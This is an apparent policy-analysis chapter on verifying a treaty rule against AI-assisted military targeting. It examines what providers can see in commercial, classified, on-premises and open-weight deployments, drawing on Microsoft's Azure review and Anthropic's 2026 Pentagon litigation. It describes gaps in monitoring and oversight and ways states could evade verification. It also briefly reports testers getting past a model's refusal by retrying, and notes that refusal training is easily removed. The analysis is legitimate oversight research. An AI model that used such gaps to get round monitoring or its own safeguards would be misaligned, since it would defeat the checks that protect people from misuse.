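In 2025 Microsoft investigated how the Israeli military was using its Azure cloud. According to SecurityWeek, an Associated Press investigation had used internal Microsoft data to link several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit. Microsoft interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms.

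On 6 August *The Guardian* reported that the military was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, gathered through mass surveillance. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. In September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled specific cloud storage and AI subscriptions.

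The second review used Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, neither Microsoft nor its investigators opened the ministry's content. Smith said *The Guardian* had sources outside the company with information that Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments. So the allegation came from people, and the company's records supported it but might not have led to it by themselves.

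Business records were useful here partly because the customer stored so much data. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) reports that leaked documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, although it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200. If the planning tool produced a target list every hour for a year, it would use about 118 million tokens. At roughly four characters per token, that is about half a gigabyte of text, which is less than a twenty-millionth of the data in the Netherlands and too little to notice on a ministry's bill.

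The records also couldn't show what the ministry did with the stored calls. According to The Decoder, intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that the military used them to prepare airstrikes and identify targets in Gaza. An investigator would have needed to read the content or see inside the headquarters to test this. Microsoft's terms already required human oversight when customers used its AI, which is similar to the targeting rule. But its billing data couldn't show whether an officer had checked anything.

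Microsoft also could not see software that the ministry ran on its own servers, or the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. Amazon and Google had agreed to build data centres in Israel under the Nimbus programme, partly to keep government data out of foreign regulators' reach. After *The Guardian*'s story, the military reportedly moved the phone data out of the Netherlands, and sources said Unit 8200 had planned to transfer it to Amazon. Microsoft had stopped providing a service that was being used in breach of its terms, but a treaty verifier would have lost track of the data.

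Microsoft is a US company, but in this case some of the people who knew the customer best worked in Israel. The company reportedly investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its services, and the subsidiary's head left in 2026. In response to the case, Microsoft is also reviewing how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States. It didn't say why, but an employee with a local clearance may have a legal duty to keep the customer's secrets from head office. A provider can therefore in practice answer to two states, one of which may be the state under suspicion.

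### Suspicious purchases and sanctioned ships

The International Atomic Energy Agency has used information from companies for about twenty years. Libya's secret nuclear weapons programme, revealed in December 2003, had relied on an international buying network that the agency had no specific tools to trace. In November 2004 the agency set up a unit to analyse nuclear trade, and in 2006 it began asking governments for information, according to *Unfair Trade* by Tarvainen (2009), who headed the unit. A state building a secret programme still has to buy sensitive equipment on the open market. A supplier may receive an odd enquiry, refuse it and tell its government, which may pass the information to the agency.

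By the end of 2007 the agency had contacted about 20 states. Several voluntarily gave it details, in confidence, of refused exports and unsuccessful enquiries. The agency's secretariat had also wanted its board to ask every member state for such information, but the committee that considered the idea adopted no recommendations.

Analysts use these reports to test a state's declarations. Some governments hand over the complete original enquiry, in which the buyer may not be honest about what the goods are for (Marinova, 2014, *Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities*). In 2017 the unit produced about 90 reports for the groups that evaluate states (Baute and Ardhammar, 2018, *Responding to verification challenges caused by increasing nuclear-related trade*).

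An AI provider could report similarly when an army's contractor gave a false name or asked for a banned service. But a nuclear supplier reports a sale it has already refused, so it doesn't expose a paying customer. The AI provider would have to report an army that was still using its service, possibly for years. Nuclear suppliers' reports also go through their governments, which can leave out enquiries from friendly countries. Unlike the nuclear agency, an AI verifier may have no inspectors to follow up a lead.

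The monitoring of sanctions on North Korea produced more public evidence. A panel of experts set up by the UN Security Council in 2009 used commercial satellite images and ship-tracking signals to document ships passing banned cargo to one another at sea. It also drew on companies that trace stolen cryptocurrency. Other analysts could check much of this work by buying an image from a second satellite company or following the same payments on a public ledger. By contrast, usually no one besides an AI provider and its customer has a copy of the provider's request log.

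Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, and the panel stopped work a month later. That October, eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, formed their own monitoring team. The team can still publish companies' findings, but Russia and China are not members, and Russia can dismiss its reports as the work of a hostile group. A body that receives provider records would face the same danger if one power could close it with a veto.

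### The same duties for both sides

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026, in the security journal War on the Rocks) sets out a system for a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each state would have to declare any AI training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would receive narrowly defined records of chip use and compare them with chip inventories. If something looked wrong, it could ask for managed access, an inspection with agreed limits to protect other secrets.

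Daley's plan covers training runs, not what customers ask a model to do, but it could be adapted to the targeting rule. Congress would order US providers to report on the US Army's declared accounts, and China would order its providers to report on the People's Liberation Army. Both countries would exempt reports to the secretariat from their secrecy laws. The US company that could expose only foreigners would also have to report on its own government. If either country stopped the reports, the other could too, so each would have a reason to continue.

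The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent for such an exchange. Under it, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe the arrangement in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* Those inspectors observed the other side directly, but under the adapted plan the secretariat would learn about the US Army's AI use from a US company that depends on the US government for contracts and must obey its orders. Equal duties wouldn't make the reports equally reliable. Sealing the records as providers create them would help only with requests that the company had logged.

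The bargain would also be uneven for states without AI companies of their own. If Kenya's army used a US model, the army's prompts would be stored on US servers, where US authorities might obtain them in secret. Kenya would have no similar access to the US Army's prompts, so it would have good reason to prefer an international inspectorate to a pact between two AI powers.

Daley acknowledges that a state may refuse to take part if it expects a lead in AI to give it a lasting and decisive advantage, because monitoring would warn its rival. He also describes a feedback loop that better technology could worsen. A state that fears spying restricts the data it provides. The other side is then less sure that the state is complying, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the state more afraid. Provider records would be very prone to this loop because hourly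 token totals from a headquarters could show when its staff were preparing an operation. An analyst with better software might learn more from the same totals five years later.

Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what information it releases. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state, even for records of chip use. Engineers also cannot decide how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

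A duty in national law can also disappear with a change of government. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for reporting rules for cloud companies, which the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. The order is now defunct, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour an international body over mutual inspection. They used a database of 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties, compiled by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors in 95 per cent of cases, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors in 47.4 per cent. Institutions relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. These figures describe what past negotiators chose and don't prove that institutions caught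 more cheating, but findings from a neutral secretariat are harder to dismiss as political.

The proposed AI inspectorate would run a global monitoring network that combines data on power grids and semiconductor exports with "cloud API patterns" and "voluntary telemetry". Anomalies would automatically trigger an inspection, without waiting for a government to make an accusation, because in the past states have not demanded formal inspections of countries with a powerful patron.

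For the targeting rule, cloud API patterns might mean the number, timing and size of an army's requests. Andersson Sundén and colleagues don't specify which data companies would send, and the scheme's value would depend mostly on that choice. A jump in traffic might trigger an inspection, but like other metadata it wouldn't show what the army had asked. Voluntary telemetry is even weaker, since a government breaking the rule could send none.

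### Whether the new auditors would see customers' use

In September 2026 six AI companies signed a White House accord that commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An outside auditor is to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method. An auditor could report that a provider's misuse detector worked well without learning anything about a particular army.

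Anthropic and OpenAI also promised embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. On 15 October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to what its own risk teams have. But they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

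These are strong publication rights for an outside reviewer, and a treaty body might copy them. But METR couldn't use them to report that an army had asked Claude to rank targets, because it wouldn't have the prompts.

The other evaluators have less access or closer ties to the company they evaluate. Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and the two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that in October OpenAI was still finalising its contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI had just fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

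In a separate research project, Anthropic has let outsiders study how customers use Claude. Groups at Stanford and Oxford and a team from METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. They never received raw transcripts. The sample came only from consumer plans, not business or API accounts, so it wouldn't have included an army with its own API account.

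## Classified, air-gapped and on-premises deployments

The METR staff inside Anthropic can't see what customers ask Claude, and Anthropic itself can't see what the Pentagon asks on a classified network. Governments reserve these networks for secret information and people with a security clearance. Many are air-gapped, meaning they aren't connected to outside networks, so records leave only if someone takes them out.

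The best public evidence of how this works comes from two lawsuits that Anthropic brought in 2026 against the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, sets out the undisputed facts.

### How Claude reaches a classified network

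US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In 2025 they got their own version, Claude Gov, which they access through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. According to The Washington Times (2025), Anthropic expected them to use it for intelligence analysis, threat assessment, operational support and strategic planning. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, claimed that his company was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

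A new Claude model gets there in four steps:

1. Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the department or to one of its main contractors.
2. The department and the companies that run the cloud test the model's security and behaviour. Testers send prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the answers with baseline results and with people's answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the department's feedback and requests.
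3. The department approves the model for use.
4. Cleared staff start sending it prompts.

From then on, Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model doesn't change by itself either. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which must pass the same tests.

If the army headquarters moves its planning tool to a network like this, whoever runs the machines can still log the same times, token counts and text that a commercial provider would. But the parts of that record are now held in different places. The officer's name is in the army's own user directory, and the text stays on machines that the army or a cleared contractor controls. Token counts may reach the contractor if it bills by use, and perhaps the developer if its fee depends on usage. But nobody could learn anything about one headquarters from a monthly total for a whole defence ministry.

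Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor that records a risk score for prompts but can't block anything. Anthropic can't access the scores, so the customer holds the closest thing to a provider's classifier output.

A developer may still learn a little from the customer's complaints. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to fix it. An army might complain if its model refused to rank targets, and the developer would learn from the complaint what the army wanted. If the model complied, the army would have no reason to complain, so the developer would not learn of the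 request this way.

A verifier could learn more from the department's own tests. The judge found that testers prompt each model with the scenarios in which the department intends to use it. If an army's test set included ranked lists of bridges and command posts, it would be good evidence that the army planned to use the model for targeting. It wouldn't show that the army had done so, and the test set is as secret as the prompts.

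### A usage policy without a way to enforce it

By January 2026 the usage policy for the department's platforms had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection, but had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly observe how the department used the model.

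The bans also leave out most of what the targeting rule covers, so the headquarters could break the rule without breaching its contract with Anthropic. If it breached the contract too, Anthropic would find out only if somebody told the company.

These facts about access come mostly from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had a strong interest in denying any access, because the Pentagon was accusing it of having too much. But the Pentagon controlled the systems, was auditing them for malicious software and had a strong reason to contradict him. It offered no evidence against his account and used his description of the testing in its own argument. That makes his account much more credible than a company's press release, although a judge who accepts an undisputed fact hasn't tested it as an inspector would. A foreign government might also suspect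 a company and its military customer of agreeing on a convenient story, but these two were in a dispute at the time.

### The Pentagon's claim of a back door

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department told Anthropic to accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security systems.

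The justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He wrote that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour during a military operation. If Anthropic had been able to change a model inside a classified network, it might also have been able to get records out for verification.

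The government soon dropped the claim. On 17 March, Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risks of new versions. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future model before delivering it. The judge pointed out that the department tests each new model and decides when to deploy it.

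### What the courts decided

The California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the company didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. But Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld that designation two to one.

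The law at issue in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 Act covers anyone who might sabotage a product, add harmful functions to it, "extract data" from it or "otherwise manipulate" it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the company's motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" covered only hostile or deceptive acts.

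The ruling concerns what Anthropic builds into Claude before delivery, so it doesn't contradict the California findings about access after delivery. Anthropic had also told the appeals court that it had no visibility and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon deployed a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

For a treaty, the words "extract data" may matter more than "manipulate". If a developer built a reporting channel into a classified model so that a verifier could receive its logs, the Pentagon could, on the plain words of the Act, treat that developer as a supply chain risk and exclude it. The lawyers writing in National Law Review warn that even ordinary features might now qualify, such as the ability to push software updates or to cut off a customer who hasn't paid. A treaty that relied on reports from US developers would need an exemption in US law.

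The decision may not be final, because on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

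### An executive's question to a contractor

Michael's memo also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations, although the contract clearly allowed that use. In court the matter became known as the "Operation Incident". *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, says that Anthropic itself gave the court media reports identifying the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

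According to Michael, an Anthropic executive, whom he didn't name, made a comment to a company that supplies the department with operational support software. The evidence doesn't establish whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, thought the use was wrong or illegal, or had some other concern. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the government acted against the company, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

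Anthropic couldn't view the department's prompts, so the executive presumably heard about the operation from colleagues, contractors or the press. As in Microsoft's review of the Israeli military's Azure use, people knew things that the company's records didn't show. A treaty verifier might therefore learn more by interviewing a contractor's staff than by asking the developer for logs. But the comment didn't reveal what Claude had done in the operation, so even a full account of the conversation wouldn't show whether the model had nominated a target.

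Asking such a question can also harm a supplier. Michael listed the question among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a threat, so other companies that want to keep their defence contracts now have good reason not to ask.

Anthropic might have learned a little more under a related proposal. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception to one of its bans. Anthropic would have learned from each call that the department wanted to do something unusual, and roughly what, but an army that wanted to hide a use would not call. Michael saw the requirement as a demand for an approval role in military operations. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

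### OpenAI's claim that it can check

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day the government broke with Anthropic. The next day it published the main terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The agreement has three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. OpenAI claims its deployment will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed".

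It gives three grounds for this. The models run only in the cloud, not on edge devices, which are computers in the field, such as on a drone. OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers that it can update. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work with the government. If this works as described, OpenAI sees much more than Anthropic does, because someone at OpenAI can presumably learn what its classifiers detect.

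OpenAI doesn't explain how far that access goes. Its announcement doesn't mention logs or how long they are kept, and it doesn't specify whether cleared staff read prompts or only see scores, whether a classifier can block a request without the department's agreement, or whether any results leave the classified cloud. "In the loop" could describe an engineer who reviews flagged requests every day or one who answers questions about the software once a month.

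Updating the classifiers may also be slow. A researcher quoted by Scientific American described software changes inside the Pentagon as "excruciating", and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months. If OpenAI's classifier updates go through similar reviews, users could reword their prompts much faster than OpenAI could update its classifiers.

The ban on edge devices makes it harder to put the model inside a weapon, but it doesn't prevent a military from using the model to produce target lists. A headquarters with a network connection can use the cloud-hosted model to rank targets, then pass the list to the artillery by telephone.

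The contract is also narrower than the red lines. It forbids using the model to direct autonomous weapons independently where US law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It also bars the model from taking over other high-stakes decisions that require human approval under the same rules. So if department policy let an officer approve a ranked list at a glance, OpenAI's staff could watch it happen and correctly report no breach. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it was signed, so later policy changes, including those by a future government, wouldn't loosen it. But the contract still applies US standards rather than the treaty's.

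On 2 March OpenAI published additional terms stating that the ban on domestic surveillance includes tracking people with commercially bought data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, wouldn't use the service without a new agreement. The second term might help a verifier, because it limits which parts of the state should appear in OpenAI's records.

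The news site The Information published what it said was a memo Amodei had sent to Anthropic's staff on 27 February. In it he called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the department were saying "straight up lies". If the date is right, he sent it a day before OpenAI published its terms.

Both companies and the department had an interest in how the public saw the deal. OpenAI was defending it against the charge that it had accepted what Anthropic refused, and claimed to have more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use. Amodei had just lost his largest government customer to a competitor. The department wanted to show that a leading AI company could accept "all lawful purposes". Nobody outside these organisations has published a test of OpenAI's classifiers on the classified network, so OpenAI's claim rests on its own description. Anthropic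 at least had to defend its claim to have no access against an opponent in court.

### Pressure on other suppliers

Hegseth had ordered on 9 January that every department contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so Google and any other company that wants this work face the same demand. A supplier can still add technical safeguards, as OpenAI says it has, but it can't easily reserve the right to refuse a lawful military use.

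Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, among the supporters of its request to suspend the designation. In the California case, 38 people who work in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage open debate among those best placed to understand the technology and its potential for catastrophic misuse.

Engineers like these might also be among the few people outside the armed forces who notice a breach. In a classified deployment, they may know which features the customer asked for, what went wrong and how often the customer wanted a safeguard changed. A verifier who hopes to hear from them has to consider what happened to Anthropic after one executive's comment.

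### Finding every copy

According to Scher and Thiergart, monitoring a model's use requires finding every running copy of it. The Pentagon's attempt to remove Claude gives some idea of how hard that would be for a treaty body. In March the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, and the ban extended to contractors' work for the department.

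The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's choice of a clean break over the delay, expense and uncertainty of reviewing each system to decide whether Claude was acceptable there. A foreign verifier would have to do much the same review with less knowledge of the systems and no power to give orders.

Contractors have since been asked to certify that they don't use Claude in their work for the department. These certificates resemble the declarations that a treaty might require, and they raise some of the same problems. National Law Review asks whether the ban covers a personnel or accounting tool that runs on Claude and supports a defence contract only indirectly. A contractor could also sign a false certificate in good faith if it had bought software from another company without knowing that Claude was part of it. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*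 reports that the court's ruling covers defence work and doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The same contractor might therefore lawfully use Claude in its work for a civilian agency.

Any model that replaces Claude must pass strict security reviews before it goes onto a classified system. Each approval should leave documents that identify the model, its version and the system that will run it. If a treaty gave inspectors access to these documents, they could check them against the state's list of declared models. An army might find the documents easier to share because they wouldn't contain anyone's prompts. However, they would cover only models that went through approval.

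### On the customer's own premises

An on-premises product increases this separation because the customer runs the model on a server in its own building. The customer may be a bank that wants to keep client records from a cloud company, or an army that wants to keep its target data in the headquarters.

If the server has an outside connection, the supplier can design it to report faults, software versions and the number of tokens used. The customer can also agree to send prompts or classifier alerts. Without a connection, updates arrive on a disk or with a visiting engineer. The customer may export part of a log to get help with a fault, but can remove the text first.

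The supplier's sales records then become the main evidence outside the building. They show who bought the server, where it went and how many chips it has. This is enough to prove that a ministry could run a certain model, but it barely narrows down what the ministry used the model for. If each chip processes 2,000 tokens per second, as Cankaya and colleagues assume, an eight-chip server could handle about 1.4 billion tokens a day, or around 100,000 of the planning tool's target lists. A headquarters that needed one list an hour would use a tiny fraction of that capacity, and could do its supply paperwork on the same machine.

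The supplier could collect more information by selling a licence that expires. Every three months, for instance, the customer would have to send back a token count signed by the server to get a new licence. The count would confirm that the machine was still in use and show roughly how heavily. However, an army would be reluctant to need a company's permission to keep its software running in wartime. The Pentagon raised the same fear about Anthropic, which turned out to have no such control.

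### Who sees what

The table compares these arrangements. The Claude Gov entries are based on the court record, and the OpenAI entries on the company's own announcement. The on-premises entries describe a typical product, and the terms could differ between contracts.

| Arrangement | Who knows the user | Who sees the volume | Who sees the content | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's commercial service | Developer, at least by account | Developer | Developer, unless the contract rules out storage | Developer, by refusing requests or closing the account |
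| Claude Gov on a classified network | The department and probably its contractors | The department, probably its contractors, and perhaps Anthropic through bills | The department and perhaps its contractors, but not Anthropic | The department; Anthropic only through its contract or the next model |
| OpenAI's classified cloud | The department; OpenAI's access undisclosed | The department and probably OpenAI | The department and OpenAI's classifiers; staff access undisclosed | The department; OpenAI, through its safety software or by ending the contract |
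| On-premises server with a connection | Customer | Customer, and the supplier if the server reports it | Customer, unless it shares logs | Customer; perhaps the supplier, by withholding a licence |
| On-premises server, air-gapped | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |

OpenAI's arrangement is the only classified one in the table in which the developer's own staff might see a breach as it happens. Suppose one of its cleared engineers notices that the headquarters approves every target list within a second. She can tell cleared colleagues, and OpenAI can complain to the department or end the contract. But if the requests are classified, she can't describe them to a foreign inspector without the US government's permission, and OpenAI can't explain in public why it left. The inspector would learn only that the contract had ended, and couldn't tell whether the reason was a breach or money.

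A treaty could require each party to release such employees from secrecy for one agreed question, such as whether they had seen a nomination go forward without review. A yes from an engineer inside the network would be strong evidence, but a no would be weaker because the state being checked decides who gets a clearance and which systems each person may see.

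## Open-weight models on a state's own hardware

Even on a classified network, a closed model has a developer that signs a contract, delivers each new version and may employ people with clearances. An army can use an open-weight model without any of this, and the model's developer may never learn that the army is using it.

### From the download to the first request

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is one such model. Moonshot put its weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). To run it in isolation, the army headquarters would take these steps:

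1. A technician downloads the weights and free inference software to a computer with an internet connection.
2. She copies both to disks and carries them to a server with no outside connection.
3. The software loads the weights into the memory of the server's AI chips.
4. The planning tool sends its prompts to that server over the building's own network.

Only the download can leave a trace outside the state's own hardware. Hugging Face's servers can record the time, the files requested and the network address. The technician's internet company can also see a large transfer, because even a compressed copy of this model is about 1,400 gigabytes (GB) and takes about three hours to download at a gigabit per second.

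A download record is weak evidence. Universities and companies download the same files, and the army could get them from a contractor or a friendly government instead. One download can also supply any number of machines. If the request came from a defence ministry's own address, a verifier would know that the ministry had a copy on that date, but not whether anyone ever ran it.

Once an army has downloaded an open-weight model and runs it on its own hardware, any logs of its use are the army's own. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, organisations that run GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines have to manage access, logging and monitoring themselves. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government,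 says that developers permanently lose the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model once they release the weights. A later treaty against publishing weights would therefore not affect the copies that states already had.

A developer can still limit a model before release. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training, and the model solved 81 per cent of the problems in one of the company's hacking tests, compared with 90.5 per cent for an unrestricted version. Removing the ability to rank a list of bridges would be much harder, because an office uses the same skill to rank late deliveries.

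Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI warns that a user with the weights can often undo this training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task in AISI's tests, but the testers got past the refusal by retrying a few times. Z.ai planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions of its next model, GLM-5.3, for verified users. Critics quoted in CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* said such safeguards are harder to enforce once others can download and alter the model.

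### Renting an open-weight model

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of downloading them. The company runs the model in its own data centre, sells access through an API, and can keep the same kinds of records as OpenAI. If a US company hosts Kimi, a verifier has to request the logs from that company, not from Moonshot, Kimi's developer.

An outside company that hosts an open-weight model might not keep the text its customers send and receive. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the discussion site LessWrong, researchers who test models on secret questions may rent Chinese open-weight models from outside hosts with zero data retention. An army could choose the same terms to keep its own text secret.

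An army could also rent the bare machines and install the model itself. The cloud company would then know who was paying, for how many chips and for how long, but the prompts would go to software the army controlled.

### Why a licence doesn't help

An open-weight model usually comes with a licence. Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. However, a company that sells access to it and bills more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name. Moonshot has some chance of enforcing these conditions because it can look at a rival's product and estimate its sales.

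If Moonshot's license banned military targeting, the army could still download and run the same files, and nothing in the weights would check who was using them or send a report. Moonshot would learn of a breach only if somebody told it. It could then sue, but it couldn't switch off the copy. Anthropic's contractual bans on certain uses of its models had the same weakness on the Pentagon's classified networks, although Anthropic could at least withhold its next model.

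A ban might reduce military use a little by discouraging a law-abiding contractor from building the planning tool on Kimi, but it would give a verifier no information about the use that continued.

### How much hardware it takes

The weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run the model. The amount they need is:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights. Developers commonly store each one in 16 bits, and users can compress them to 4 bits with some loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, a model with 1.05 trillion parameters needs 1.05 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 525 billion bytes, or 525 GB. A server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB of memory, so the model fits with 115 GB left over. The software needs some of that as working memory for the text it is processing, and it needs more when prompts are longer or more people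 use the model at once. Real files also tend to be somewhat larger than the formula suggests, because some parts of a model compress badly.

Amazon's Ergo, whose weights were released on 1 December 2026, is close to this example. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) links to an entry that lists it at 1.1 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 550 GB, leaving 90 GB free on the same server.

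Kimi K3.1 Pro is much larger, at 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only about 104 billion of them for any one token, which saves computing time but little memory, because the next token may need different parameters. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* notes that being able to download this model is far from being able to run it.

The table applies the formula to these two models and to three smaller ones from a list by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It covers only the weights and uses the rounded sizes in the models' names or descriptions.

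| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | 80 GB chips needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 62 GB | 15.5 GB | 1 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | 1 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 470 GB | 117.5 GB | 2 |
| Amazon's Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 550 GB | 7 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 |

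In practice the army would buy three eight-chip servers for Kimi and one for Ergo. Both installations are far too small for Baker and colleagues' verification scheme to cover.

### What a state gives up by going local

The best closed models are available only through their developers or approved partners, so a state that insists on running a downloaded model has to accept a weaker one. Researchers usually express the difference as a lag, which is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

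In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Seven months earlier it had estimated a lag of around three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found a longer lag of about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2, released in June, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

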